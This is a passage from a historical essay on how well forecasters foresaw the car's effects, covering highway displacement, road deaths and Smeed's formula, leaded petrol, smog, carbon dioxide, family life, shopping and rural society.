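Mohl argues that highway builders knew they would destroy neighbourhoods and thought this acceptable for the sake of new roads and redevelopment. This explanation competes with the account above, in which bad institutions kept good advice from being followed.

Around the time of the 1956 Act, members of Congress and highway officials knew that the highway programme might displace up to 90,000 people a year. Over thirteen years that comes to 1.17 million, which is close to later estimates of how many people lost their homes. The forecast was far more accurate than most traffic forecasts of the period. In August 1956 Arthur Burns, who chaired Eisenhower's Council of Economic Advisers, objected to relocation payments in a housing bill because he worried that Congress might extend them to people displaced by highways and "run up costs in the process".

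Officials had a reasonable forecast, so ignorance cannot explain why displaced tenants received no help. Officials decided that the tenants should bear the burden. Funding rules and engineers' habits made that decision easier, but Congress wrote the rules and knew of the alternative.

Mohl's argument works less well for what happened afterwards. Officials foresaw the demolition but misjudged much of what followed. Many supporters of clearance seem to have believed that displaced families would find better homes and that expressways would revive downtown. These beliefs were convenient, but they were also forecasts, and both were wrong. Segregation in the housing market should have cast doubt on the first.

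### The freeway revolts

Opposition grew once people could see the demolition. In 1959 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors opposed seven of the city's ten planned expressways and gave up $280 million in federal money, according to Canna. Eisenhower asked his adviser John Bragdon to review the programme, and Bragdon's final report recommended dropping 1,700 miles of urban highway and delaying work in cities until they had plans. The report came out in January 1961, a few days before Eisenhower left office, and had little effect.

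Most protests failed to stop the roads, and Norton explains that city politicians found them hard to support for long. Robert Wagner, for example, promised to oppose the planned route of the Cross-Bronx Expressway when he ran for mayor of New York in the 1950s, but he changed his mind after Moses warned him that the city would lose state and federal money. Opponents did better later. Mayor John Lindsay helped stop the Lower Manhattan Expressway in 1969, during his re-election campaign. In 1970 Governor Francis Sargent of Massachusetts, who had once run the state's road-building agency, halted much of the freeway construction in Boston and said that he and others had been wrong to think highways were the only answer.

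The revolts influenced national policy as well as individual roads, and few new urban freeways were under construction by 1970. But the revolts came too late for most of the people the interstates displaced. They also depended on political connections, and the Congress for the New Urbanism notes that Black and Brown communities often had fewer connections than white ones.

### Living beside a freeway

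New roads also harmed people who lived beside them and kept their homes. The economists Brinkman and Lin have studied these local harms, which include noise, pollution and the barrier a freeway puts between neighbours. To see whether the roads affected how long people lived, Valenzuela-Casasempere linked the 1950 census to records of people who died between 1988 and 2007 at the age of 65 or over, and compared residents of the same neighbourhoods who lived at different distances from the road.

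People living within 100 metres of a new interstate died about a month earlier on average than those living 100 to 200 metres away. The loss was about the same for people whose homes the road had destroyed. The study found no difference beyond 100 metres. The average loss is small, but the records omit everyone who died before 1988, including anyone the upheaval killed within a few years. The study attributes about a quarter of the effect on displaced people to moving away and losing touch with their community, but these factors explain little of the effect on those who lived beside the road.

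His most surprising result is that relocation payments removed the whole loss of life expectancy among displaced people. He compared people in the same state who lost their homes before and after it began to offer payments. He calculates that each dollar returned about $13, counting only the value of longer lives. An average payment of $110 seems too small to have had such a large effect. States may have started to treat displaced families better in other ways at about the same time, and the advice that came with the money may have helped. Even a tenth of the estimated benefit would have more than covered the payments, which Burns had feared would run up costs.

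## Forecasts of road deaths, polluted air and climate change

Around 1900, many writers compared cars with horses and expected cars to make cities quieter and cleaner, but people who later lived beside expressways had to put up with noise and exhaust.

Some of the car's harms were easier to foresee than others. Cars killed people from the start, and people argued over who was to blame. Specialists in industrial disease warned about lead in petrol before it went on general sale, and the companies selling it disputed the warning. Physicists and geochemists predicted that burning fuel would warm the climate, but they had no part in planning roads and seldom discussed cars. There seems to be no record of anyone predicting the kind of smog that Los Angeles had by 1943.

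### The promise of clean, quiet streets

In February 1896 the American trade magazine *The Horseless Age* predicted that motor vehicles would make city streets more peaceful, according to *Greg O’s Garage*, a series of posts about the magazine. A newspaper article of August 1899, *The Marvelous Vogue of the Automobile*, explained that cities used cobbles because they withstood metal tyres and horseshoes. If every vehicle had a motor and air-filled tyres, the article predicted, all streets could be paved with asphalt and the clatter would stop. There would be little refuse to sweep up, and city people would no longer need to go to the country for quiet.

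Horse manure was a serious problem, although the well-known story that experts expected it to bury whole cities is doubtful. New York had 120,000 horses in 1908, when the country had about 198,000 motor vehicles. A writer that year, quoted in American Heritage's *Urban Pollution Many Long Years Ago*, called the horses "a terrible tax upon human life". The forecast was right that the manure would disappear along with the horses.

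The 1899 article was wrong about noise, mainly because it assumed that electric vehicles would become the dominant type. It predicted kerbside sockets where a driver could buy a charge for a nickel. The assumption was reasonable, since American factories in 1900 built more electric cars than petrol ones, and more steam cars than either. But the forecast's weakness was visible by 1903, when Beavan's British book *Tube, train, tram, and car; or Up-to-date locomotion* described electric and steam carriages as perfectly noiseless and added that petrol cars were not.

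The article predicted that every man would one day have a car, but it did not discuss what that many vehicles would do to the quiet streets it promised. A single car may well be cleaner and quieter than a horse and cart, but by 1930 the United States had nearly 27 million motor vehicles, almost all burning petrol.

### Who was to blame for the deaths

Motor vehicles killed 36 people in the United States in 1900, 12,155 in 1920 and 31,204 in 1930, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Transportation Indicators for Motor Vehicles and Airlines* (2003). Deaths per 100 million miles driven fell from 45 in 1909 to 15 in 1930, but Americans drove more than four times as far in 1930 as in 1920, so total deaths kept rising.

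Norton argues that most city people before the 1920s saw the car as an intruder on streets meant for walking, streetcars and children's games. Critics called drivers "speed demons" and their cars "death cars", and parents assumed that a child killed in the street was innocent. In 1921 a newspaper editor in Providence, Rhode Island, wrote that the different kinds of modern traffic could not all use a street safely at the same time. That was correct, but it left open which kind should give way.

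Car clubs, dealers and manufacturers at first worked with other groups on safety, but in the mid-1920s they began to argue that streets existed for cars. They called low speed limits an attack on freedom, and they labelled respectable people "jaywalkers" for crossing the road where they had always crossed it. By 1930 most street users accepted the rule that streets were for cars, including many who broke it, and the American Automobile Association had taken the lead in teaching road safety in schools. Norton thinks the car's reputation in cities improved less because cars killed fewer people than because others came to share responsibility for the deaths. The national figures fit this view, since deaths rose by half between 1925 and 1930, as the argument was dying down.

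Once people accepted cars in the street, they looked to better roads and better-behaved pedestrians to reduce the deaths. Futurama, the General Motors exhibit of 1939, showed a city of 1960 that ran entirely on cars and had no accidents. In 1960, 36,399 Americans died on the roads, 18 percent more than in 1939. The exhibit was right that driving would become safer, since the risk per mile had halved, but the increase in driving more than offset that gain. Congress first provided for national safety standards for new cars in 1966, some forty years after the anger that Norton describes.

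### Smeed's formula

The best-known attempt to put road deaths into an equation came from R. J. Smeed of Britain's Road Research Laboratory, where Tanner later worked on car ownership. Smeed (1949), in *Some statistical aspects of road safety research*, compared accident rates in different countries. From 1938 figures for 20 countries, he derived

D = 0.0003(np²)^(1/3)

where D is the number of road deaths in a year, n the number of motor vehicles and p the number of people. Dividing both sides by n gives

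D/n = 0.0003(n/p)^(−2/3)

so deaths per vehicle fall as vehicles per person rise. If a country doubles its vehicles and its population stays the same, the formula gives 26 percent more deaths but 37 percent fewer deaths per vehicle.

In 1972 the United States had about 119 million vehicles and 210 million people. Multiplying 119 million by the square of 210 million gives about 5.2 × 10²⁴. The cube root of that is about 174 million, and 0.0003 times 174 million is about 52,000 deaths. The table repeats the calculation for other years. Vehicle numbers up to 1990 come from the Federal Highway Administration and recorded deaths from the Census Bureau. Later figures come from two federal safety agencies, FMCSA for 2019 (*Trends Table 6. All Motor Vehicle Fatal Crash Statistics, 1975-2019*) and NHTSA for 2023.

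| Year | Vehicles (millions) | People (millions) | Deaths by formula | Recorded deaths | Error of formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 29.8 | 130 | 24,000 | 31,083 | −23% |
| 1950 | 49.2 | 152 | 31,000 | 33,186 | −6% |
| 1972 | 118.8 | 210 | 52,000 | 55,600 | −6% |
| 1990 | 188.8 | 250 | 68,000 | 44,599 | +53% |
| 2019 | 276.5 | 328 | 93,000 | 36,096 | +158% |
| 2023 | 305.7 | 335 | 97,000 | 40,901 | +138% |

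The choice of data makes little difference here. Using the Census Bureau's count of 122.6 million vehicles for 1972, which probably includes motorcycles, would add only about 1 percent to the result. Recorded deaths since 1976 leave out people who died more than 30 days after the crash, but this omission is far too small to explain the later errors.

Coming within 6 percent after 34 years, with four times as many vehicles, is impressive but partly luck, because the formula was much further off for the United States in 1938, the year its data came from. *Population and registered vehicle data vs road deaths* argues that the formula predicts poorly even for the original countries, and that its apparent fit is partly an illusion. If one person in 5,000 died on the roads each year, however many vehicles there were, deaths per vehicle would still fall neatly as vehicles per person rose, because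 the number of vehicles appears on both sides. Broughton, in *Predictive models of road accident fatalities*, tested the formula almost forty years later and complained that some writers had "glorified" it as a law. Smeed was more modest, saying on a visit to Montreal in 1973 or 1974 that he did not know why it held.

By then the formula was about to stop holding. Gaudry and Fridstrøm (2023) point out in *Road traffic intensity of GDP and the explanation of national peaks* that road deaths peaked between 1970 and 1974 in 18 rich countries, including nine in 1972. From the mid-1970s the formula predicted far too many deaths. Gaudry and Fridstrøm found that 1 percent more vehicles went with about 0.4 percent more deaths in data from the 1930s and 1940s, but that the link had disappeared in data for 1965 to 1998.

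Safety policy is one obvious explanation. American deaths per mile rose between 1961 and 1966, the year Congress passed traffic safety laws, and then fell every year for a decade. In 1974, when the country adopted a 55-mile-an-hour limit during the oil crisis, deaths dropped by 16 percent while driving dropped by only 2.5 percent. Gaudry and Fridstrøm doubt that such measures can account for so many peaks in so few years, because a new law usually lowers a trend without reversing it. They think the cause was a change in the economy. For each unit of final output, rich countries had been doing less of the intermediate work that puts traffic on the road, such as making parts and hauling materials. Some of that work and its accidents moved to poorer countries.

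This may help explain the timing, but it can hardly explain the whole decline. American driving more than doubled between 1972 and 2001, while deaths per mile fell by two-thirds. Rich countries also introduced seat-belt rules, speed limits and drink-driving laws at around the same time, so the fact that their road deaths peaked close together is only weak evidence that policy didn't matter.

The geographer John Adams took the opposite view. He tested the formula on 62 countries in 1980, found almost the same slope as Smeed had, and concluded that safer cars and roads had made no difference because drivers responded by taking more risks. But a similar slope does not show this, because the whole line could have moved down, with every country having fewer deaths than before at the same number of vehicles per person.

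Adams also read the formula as a national learning curve, according to Wang, Hensher and Ton in *Modelling Road Safety Trends and Predicting Road Fatalities in Australia*. If that is right, passing safety laws is presumably one of the ways a country learns, and the formula already allows for some of them. Assuming "no change in policy" in a forecast could therefore mean that the laws stay as they are, or that countries keep improving them at the old pace. Either way, the gap of 57,000 deaths in 2019 includes the effects of better medicine, changes in who drives and where, and any fault in the formula, so it is not a count of lives saved by legislation.

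Britain's Steering Group was more careful in 1963. It expected annual road deaths, which stood at 6,709 in 1962, to rise with traffic "unless effective steps can be taken". Deaths rose to almost 8,000 in 1966, then fell over the following decades while traffic grew. Because the forecast was conditional, it is hard to judge whether it was right.

### Lead in petrol

An engine gets more work out of petrol if it compresses the fuel and air more before burning them, but with the ordinary petrol of the 1920s this made the engine knock. Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to the petrol stopped the knocking. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

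The first documented warning came four months earlier. Rosner and Markowitz (1985), in *A 'Gift of God'?*, describe a letter of October 1922 in which the chemist William Mansfield Clark told the Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. One of the service's directors objected that a study might take a year, and suggested relying on the industry for data. When the Surgeon General wrote to the chemical company DuPont, Midgley replied that there were no experimental data, but that the average street would probably be so free of lead that nobody could detect any. Clark and Midgley had thus made opposite forecasts of the amount of lead in the streets before any leaded gasoline was sold.

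General Motors then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to study the question, under a contract that eventually let the companies approve the results before publication. In October 1924 tetraethyl lead killed five workers at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey and severely poisoned 35 others. New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol. Just after the last of the five died, the Bureau of Mines published a report meant to reassure the public, but it convinced few of its critics.

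The Surgeon General called a conference on leaded gasoline in Washington for May 20, 1925. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) records the main arguments. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on industrial poisons, pointed out that lead builds up slowly in the body and seldom causes striking symptoms. She knew of no lead industry that was entirely safe, even under medical supervision. A factory could at least be supervised, she said, "but how are you going to control the whole country?" She asked the chemists to find a substitute, as British chemists had done during World War I when a solvent used on aircraft killed twelve workers.

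Robert Kehoe, a consultant to the industry, dripped leaded petrol onto some guinea pigs and left others untreated, but both groups ended up with about the same amount of lead in them because dust from old cans of tetraethyl lead stored in the same room had reached all the animals. Kehoe regarded the experiment as spoiled, but Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, thought it showed how lead would spread wherever people handled it. Henderson predicted that the poisoning would come on too gradually for people to notice, and that leaded petrol would be in almost every car before the government understood the danger.

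Frank Howard, speaking for the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which sold the lead additive, called it an "apparent gift of God". He said it would take a car perhaps 50 percent further on each gallon, when the country was worried about running out of oil. He thought it would be a mistake to give it up because of fears rather than facts. A Pennsylvania health official expected street-cleaners to flush the lead into the rivers. The industry's claim that there was no alternative was false, according to *Ethyl lead gas history*. The corporation's president, Charles Kettering, had told the conference that alcohol, unlike most of the country's petrol, worked at high compression without knocking.

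The two sides disagreed most deeply about the burden of proof. Henderson wanted the companies to show that the product was harmless before they sold it. The companies and most of the public health officials wanted evidence of harm before any ban. With a slow poison, that evidence could come only from people who had already breathed it for years.

The conference asked for a committee of seven experts and endorsed the company's decision to suspend sales in the meantime. The committee examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, in seven months and found "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that wider use might create conditions unlike those it had studied, and that longer experience might reveal chronic disease. It urged Congress to pay for further research. That research never received public funding, and for decades Ethyl and scientists it paid did most of the work. The committee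 had forecast the problem fairly well, but its warning had much less effect than its conclusion about a ban.

Federal regulators began to reduce lead in petrol in the 1970s, about fifty years after Clark's letter. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* describes a 1976–80 survey which found that nearly 80 percent of young American children had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. The level that now prompts action is 3.5. McFarland and colleagues, as cited in *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide*, estimated that leaded petrol lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by about 824 million points in total, or roughly 2.6 each. The harm is not in doubt, but any such total depends on how much a given amount of lead lowers test scores.

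Hamilton and Henderson were right that the harm from lead would be widespread and hard to see, but they were thinking of poisoning that a well-trained doctor could diagnose. The larger damage was to the intelligence of children who had no symptoms. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* dates the first convincing evidence of this damage to 1979.

### Smog in Los Angeles

Henderson also reported the carbon monoxide levels in New York's streets and garages to the 1925 conference. Specialists therefore already knew that exhaust was dangerous close to the car, but they did not foresee that it could form other pollutants miles away.

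In July 1943 a stinging haze cut visibility in downtown Los Angeles to a few blocks. Many people blamed a wartime plant that made an ingredient of synthetic rubber, but the haze came back while the plant was shut. In 1947 the county set up an air pollution agency, which targeted smoke and sulphur from factories and refineries. This made sense if the haze was like the coal smoke of London or Pittsburgh, but it did not solve the problem.

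Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, worked out what caused the haze between about 1950 and 1952. Engines give off nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel. Sunlight splits nitrogen dioxide into nitric oxide and an oxygen atom, which joins ordinary oxygen to form ozone. On its own, the nitric oxide would soon react with the ozone and remove it, but fragments of the unburned fuel use up the nitric oxide first, so the ozone accumulates. Haagen-Smit exposed petrol vapour and nitrogen dioxide to light and reproduced the haze's effects, including stinging eyes, damaged crops and cracked rubber. Refineries and fuel tanks gave off some of the vapour, but cars were a major source.

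To predict Los Angeles smog, someone would have had to know the chemistry that forms it, expect millions of cars in one sunny basin, and notice that the surrounding mountains and a layer of warm air overhead would trap their exhaust. The last two were common knowledge there by the 1930s, but nobody knew the chemistry.

Researchers paid by the oil industry disputed Haagen-Smit's results for several years after he published them. In 1953 Ford told a county supervisor that exhaust dispersed quickly and was not a pollution problem. California required exhaust controls on new cars from the 1966 model year, about fourteen years after Haagen-Smit had identified the source of the smog, and the federal government followed for 1968. Catalytic converters, which most new American cars had from 1975, also hastened the end of leaded petrol, because lead ruins them. The worst ozone readings in the Los Angeles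 region have since fallen by more than half, even though people drive far more.

### Carbon dioxide

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by five or six degrees Celsius. He was thinking of coal, and he later suggested that people in cold countries would enjoy the warmer climate. In 1938 the British engineer Guy Callendar argued that burning fuel had already begun to warm the climate, and he also expected the warming to be beneficial.

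The forecasts became more worrying in the 1950s. In 1956 the physicist Gilbert Plass calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by 3.6 degrees, and that burning fuel at the 1956 rate would add about 1.1 degrees a century. The world has since warmed by about one degree in less than seventy years, partly because it burns far more fuel than it did then. In 1957 Roger Revelle and Hans Suess, two scientists in California, wrote that humanity was carrying out a large-scale geophysical experiment. Many of their colleagues were unsure how much carbon dioxide the oceans would absorb, until measurements that began in Hawaii in 1958 showed the gas building up in the air year by year.

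In November 1965 President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers published *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*, with an appendix on carbon dioxide by a group that Revelle led. The appendix forecast that by 2000 the air would contain about 25 percent more carbon dioxide than in the nineteenth century, and that this might noticeably change the climate. The actual increase was between 25 and 30 percent, depending on the starting year. This 35-year forecast was more accurate than almost any official forecast of traffic. But it was easier in one respect, because the group needed to predict only the world's total fuel use and the share of the gas that would stay in the air, not who would burn the fuel or where.

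For the same reason, the carbon dioxide forecast added up coal, oil and natural gas and hardly concerned cars. Another chapter of the report discussed cars and predicted that the country would probably need a clean alternative to the petrol engine, but it dealt mainly with smog and other local pollution. Frank Ikard, the president of the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade body, passed both predictions on to its members that month.

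Highway planners had little reason to connect their work with climate change. Carbon dioxide was invisible, it did no harm on the road where a car released it, and cars produced only part of it. The International Energy Agency estimates that cars and vans still account for only about a tenth of the world's energy-related carbon dioxide. The first federal limits on greenhouse gases from new American cars applied to 2012 models, 47 years after Johnson's advisers reported.

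## Forecasts of changes in family life, shopping and rural society

Courtship and shopping change when many people alter their habits at about the same time, so nobody can forecast them from a single total the way Revelle's group did with carbon dioxide.

Suppose a village grocer serves 200 families and needs 150 of them to stay in business. The shop stays open after 50 families buy cars and start shopping in a bigger town, but it closes when a 51st does the same. The other 149 then have to shop elsewhere, whether or not they own a car. Someone who extrapolated from the first 50 families would have predicted no effect. A better forecast would need the grocer's costs and a good estimate of how many more families were about to switch.

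Families also needed places to drive to. In 1905 there were no supermarkets, motels or drive-in cinemas, and no one would build them until enough customers had cars. In *The Big Change*, the journalist Frederick Lewis Allen (1952) described how the car could not have its full effects until there were affordable cars, good roads and filling stations, each of which made the others more useful. Allen began with a forecast from 1906 that later looked wrong. Woodrow Wilson, then president of Princeton University, said that nothing had done more than the car to spread socialist feeling, because it displayed the arrogance of the rich. At the time, a guidebook told motorists driving from Vermont to Montreal that they needed chains on all four wheels in wet weather. Few people but the rich would have put up with that for pleasure, but within twenty years factory workers were buying cars on credit.

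### What the Lynds saw in Muncie

The sociologists Robert and Helen Lynd studied Muncie, Indiana, in 1924 and 1925 and compared it with the town of 1890. They published the results in 1929 as *Middletown*. The historian Richard Jensen notes that they borrowed their plan from anthropologists, who tried to describe a whole small society under six headings, from getting a living to religious practice. The Lynds left out Muncie's Black residents, so the book is incomplete even as a portrait of one town.

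Macmillan's *American Voices* includes extracts with some of the Lynds' figures on cars. At the end of 1923 Muncie had 6,221 cars, or about two for every three families. A local finance company told the Lynds that 75 to 90 percent of buyers paid in instalments, and that a man earning $35 a week often planned to spend one week's pay each month on the car, which is 23 percent of a year's wages. Irrante's *The Road to Autopia* quotes a mother of nine who told the Lynds that her family would sooner do without clothes than without the car.

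Many families told the Lynds that the car held the family together. The Lynds also asked 730 pupils in the upper years of the high school to rank twelve possible sources of disagreement with their parents. Boys ranked use of the car fifth and girls ranked it fourth, and the Lynds thought the car might be "an increasing decentralizing agent". The word "increasing" makes this a mild prediction, but it gives no size or date. Almost everything else they wrote about the car was observation. The rankings are also hard to interpret, because the girls ranked three other sources of disagreement higher and no one could have asked pupils in 1890 about cars.

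On courtship, the Lynds reported that young people would drive to a dance twenty miles away without asking anyone's permission. Allen's 1931 chapter *The Revolution in Manners and Morals* also discussed this freedom and described a change in cars that forecasters would have had trouble guessing. The share of new American cars with closed bodies rose from about 10 percent in 1919 to nearly 83 percent by 1927, which gave couples privacy even in winter. But petting parties were apparently common by 1916, when most cars were still open, so closed cars can't have started the change in behavior. Allen also blamed the war, prohibition, films, popular versions of Freud and the new independence of women with jobs. To predict the morals of 1925, a forecaster in 1905 would have had to foresee most of these influences as well as the changes in cars.

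Clergymen disagreed about how the car would affect church attendance. Preachers warned that young people would give up Sunday services for the open road, according to *An Answer to Prayer or Something to Pray About?* (2016), but most clergymen in a 1921 poll cited in America in Class' *Automobile* called the car an ally of the church. The optimists did better for the next forty years, as church membership rose as a share of the American population until about 1960. Meanwhile, small rural congregations lost members to churches in larger towns. The car had more effect on which church people attended than on how many people went, which was the question the clergy had debated.

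### Ogburn's chains of effects

William Ogburn directed the research that President Hoover's committee published in 1933 as *Recent Social Trends*. According to *Sociology and Scientism*, he had introduced the phrase "cultural lag" in 1922 for the idea that laws, customs and family habits take time to adjust to a new technology. If so, someone who looks for second-order effects soon after an invention arrives may be too early to see them.

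Most of *Recent Social Trends* documented changes that had already started. Malcolm Willey and Stuart Rice, who wrote its chapter on communication, concluded that cars and telephones had increased people's local contacts more than their distant ones. Their finding usefully corrected the common belief that the car was breaking up local life, but it described the recent past. Ogburn's chapter on inventions, written with S. C. Gilfillan, came closer to a method of forecasting and listed 150 effects of radio. *Innovation Without the Word* (2013) counts Ogburn and Gilfillan among the first academics to study technological innovation systematically.

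The profile *William Fielding Ogburn* explains that Ogburn's method started with the uses of an invention and the habits that grew up around them. He then asked what each habit would change and what that change would lead to, expecting the influence to weaken at every step. He enjoyed speculating about a chain from the tin can to the falling birth rate.

Another of his chains also ended in the birth rate, but started with the car:

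1. A family decides to own a car.
2. The cost of buying and running it competes with the cost of raising a child.
3. The family puts off having the child.
4. Some of these families end up smaller than they would have been.

Some invented numbers show why the influence weakens. If half of all families buy a car, a fifth of those postpone a child because of it, and a quarter of the postponed children are never born, then one family in 40 has one child fewer. Each share is a guess, and the errors multiply. If the true shares were each half as large, the effect would be an eighth as large.

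The Lynds' figures on instalment payments make the second step plausible, but the effect on births is much harder to detect. Between 1945 and 1957, the number of cars in the United States more than doubled, and births rose by half. Births might have risen further without the cars, but rising incomes and earlier marriage mattered far more.

### The aviation forecasts of 1946

Ogburn applied the same chain to aircraft. *The social effects of aviation* (Ogburn, Adams and Gilfillan, 1946) is a 755-page forecast of how flying would change American life for the rest of the century. It covers 21 areas, including religion, crime, farming and marketing. Its population chapter predicted that aviation would "probably" reduce births "slightly", because some families would have fewer children to pay for an aircraft.

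In 2000 the United States had roughly 220,000 aircraft outside the airlines and the armed forces. If each had belonged to a different family, and each family had therefore had one fewer child over 25 years, the country would have had about 9,000 fewer births a year out of 4 million, or 0.2 percent. Most of the aircraft did not belong to young families, so the true effect must have been far smaller. The prediction was wrong about the size of the effect, unless "slightly" includes effects too small to measure. The reasoning about family budgets was sensible enough, but it depended on a forecast that family aircraft would become common, and they never did.

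The sociologist Daniel Bell later mocked this passage, writing in a comment quoted in Caslon Analytics' *forecasting* that one rubs one's eyes "in 'slight' astonishment". He also remarked that 21 areas of life made an exhaustive list of effects for a single cause. The second criticism is more serious, because starting from one invention makes it easy to find things it might influence but gives no way to compare its influence with that of other causes. A forecaster who started from the birth rate and asked what would change it over fifty years would be very unlikely to list private aircraft.

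*The Social and Cultural History of Aviation and Spaceflight* is kinder to the book. It calls Ogburn a voice of reason at a time when promoters were wildly optimistic about flying, and credits this to his interest in what ordinary people thought. By that account, he was better than the industry at judging how many people would fly, which is the part of the problem on which a sociologist could gather evidence.

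Ogburn did not always make a prediction. In a 1947 article excerpted in Litwin Books' *An illustration of the difficulty of being a good futurist*, he said nobody knew how much use people would make of a machine that printed a newspaper at home from a radio signal. The ordinary printed paper was a cheap substitute, he said, although farmers who waited a long time for delivery might want the machine. The radio newspaper never caught on, so even a carefully reasoned list of its possible effects on family life would have been wasted work.

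### Villages and country schools

Suppose a farmer will travel up to an hour to reach a shop, and villages stand eight miles apart in every direction. With a horse and wagon at 5 miles an hour, the farmer can reach about 79 square miles, enough for one village. In a car at 20 miles an hour, the range grows to about 1,257 square miles and some twenty villages. The local shopkeeper, who could once more or less count on the farmer's trade, now competes with shops in about nineteen other places, some of which may be larger towns.

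Before the United States began its parcel post in 1913, rural merchants campaigned against it because they expected the big mail-order firms to take their customers and ruin them. There seems to be no record of anyone making the same forecast about the car before the Model T reached farm districts after 1908. The merchants were right that country shops would lose customers, but the main cause was the car, so stopping the parcel post would not have saved the shops.

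School consolidation also had advocates before the car. In 1869 Massachusetts allowed towns to spend public money on carrying pupils to school, and in 1897 a committee of the National Education Association recommended closing small rural schools and taking the children to larger ones by wagon. The committee said little about how soon other states would follow. The country still had about 149,000 one-teacher schools in 1930, but the number fell to about 60,000 by 1950 and 1,800 by 1970.

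Motor buses and surfaced roads let schools collect children from a much wider area than a horse-drawn wagon could serve. School consolidation had other causes too, since farm families were leaving the land and many districts no longer had enough pupils. Still, the reformers of 1897 came as close as anyone to predicting a second-order effect of motor transport on rural life. They were not thinking about motors, but they knew what they wanted to do with faster transport if they could get it.

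### The suburban shopping centre

Wells had expected shops to stay in the city centre, and no one around 1900 seems to have forecast a large group of shops with its own car park, miles from downtown. The developer J. C. Nichols opened an early version, the Country Club Plaza in Kansas City, in 1923. Fairbank remarked on suburban branch stores two decades later.

The nearest thing to an early prediction of the shopping mall was a design for a post-war suburban shopping centre that Victor Gruen and Elsie Krummeck published in *Architectural Forum* in 1943. Gruen was an architect who wanted to design such centres. His Southdale, near Minneapolis, opened in 1956 as the first fully enclosed shopping mall with heating and air conditioning. It would be odd to give him much credit for foreseeing malls, since he helped to create them.

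Gruen expected shopping centres to give scattered suburbs a place to meet, with clinics, libraries and public events alongside the shops, and he planned homes and a park around Southdale. Developers mostly copied the shops and the parking, since a library pays less rent than a shop. In 1978 Gruen publicly disowned what they had built. He had predicted the new kind of business correctly but misjudged what its owners would find profitable.

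### Driving as housework

The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that driving became a new form of unpaid labour because customers of these new shops had to fetch the goods themselves. At the start of the twentieth century, grocers, butchers and ice men delivered to the door, and doctors visited the sick at home. Between the wars, self-service shops could charge less because customers carried their own purchases away. As more families bought cars, delivery services shrank, leaving fewer for families without a car. The work passed from a paid delivery man to a housewife, who also drove children to lessons and to the doctor. Cowan thought the middle-class housewife of 1950 did much of her work in the car, as her counterpart a century earlier had done at the cast-iron stove.

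Time-use surveys support at least part of this argument. Joann Vanek reported in *Time Spent in Housework* (1974) that American women without paid jobs did about 52 hours of housework a week in the 1920s and 55 in the 1960s, despite new appliances. Shopping and related travel had grown from less than two hours a week to about one full working day. Valerie Ramey estimated in 2009 that women aged 18 to 64 spent about six hours a week less on work at home in 1965 than in 1900. Her figures include women with paid jobs, so they don't directly contradict Vanek's, but they make it harder to claim that housework as a whole didn't shrink. Cowan's point about what the work consisted of is therefore safer than any claim about total hours.

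Nobody seems to have predicted this change, and Allen, a good observer, expected nearly the opposite in 1931. He wrote that women were gradually escaping the drudgery of housekeeping. He had decent evidence, because between 1914 and 1924 the use of commercial laundries had grown by 57 percent and the output of bakeries by 60 percent. He also mentioned that housewives were learning to order their shopping by telephone, but this saved them a trip only as long as shops would deliver. Washing machines later brought much of the laundry back into the home.

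Forecasters had little reason to look for the car's effect on household work, because employment figures counted paid delivery men but not women who drove to the grocer. Wells had estimated the size of future cities from the journey to work, and later forecasters mostly did the same.

### The car and the traffic jam

Writers on technology often repeat the remark that anyone can predict the car but the traffic jam is hard to predict. The quotation researcher Garson O'Toole (2025), in *Predicting traffic jams, drive-in theaters, and the sexual revolution*, traces one version to a 1953 essay by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who thought it easy to predict a car in 1880 but "very hard to predict a traffic problem". In a later essay, "Future? Tense!", quoted in the forum post *Asimov on science fiction the reaction not the action*, Asimov wrote that the important prediction was "not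 the automobile, but the parking problem". He imagined a satire from 1880, called "Crunch!", whose hero spends all day looking for parking.

People usually attribute the best-known wording, that a good science fiction story should be able to predict the traffic jam, to Frederik Pohl. Lex Books' *A good science fiction story should be able to predict* credits him but gives no date or source, so Asimov's 1953 sentence is more likely to be the original.

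The first half of the remark is only partly true. The Federal Highway Administration reviewed a set of predictions from 1892 and found that they included electric carriages but nothing like the future of the car and the highway. After 1900 the car became easy to predict, at least in outline. In 1900 the bicycle manufacturer Albert Pope forecast that large American cities would have more cars than horses within ten years (quoted in Flink 2010, *Car Culture*). Pope was right about the direction but almost certainly wrong about the date, given how many horses New York still had in 1908. British forecasters then underestimated the number of cars for thirty years.

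The parking problem was easier to predict than Asimov suggested, because doing so required only an adoption forecast and some arithmetic. If 10,000 people drive to work downtown alone, and each parked car takes up 300 square feet including room to manoeuvre, they need about 69 acres of parking. The newspaper writer who predicted in 1899 that every man would own a car could have done this calculation but didn't, which supports Asimov's view that people seldom work out the consequences of such a forecast. But early warnings about induced traffic show that some planners did foresee traffic jams.

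The remark is much better supported for changes in how people treat one another. Robert Heinlein, another science-fiction writer, claimed in a 1966 collection that no author he knew of had foreseen what the car would do to courtship. In 1972 the editor Gardner Dozois said that most science fiction could predict the car, some could predict the drive-in cinema, and hardly any could predict how the drive-in would change teenagers' sexual behaviour. Heinlein was relying on his own reading, which is weaker evidence than a systematic search. The accounts by the Lynds and by Allen don't contradict him, because they appeared when young people in Muncie could already use the family car.

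## What share of forecasts came true

Heinlein and Dozois judged science fiction from memory, which favours striking cases. Finding out how often forecasters are right requires collecting old predictions, however clever or silly they look, and checking them all by the same rule. Few people have done this, and fewer still have counted predictions about a technology's effects on society separately from those about the technology itself.

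### American predictions from 1890 to 1940

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions that Americans made in that half-century, when the car spread across the United States, with what happened afterwards. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about technical change.

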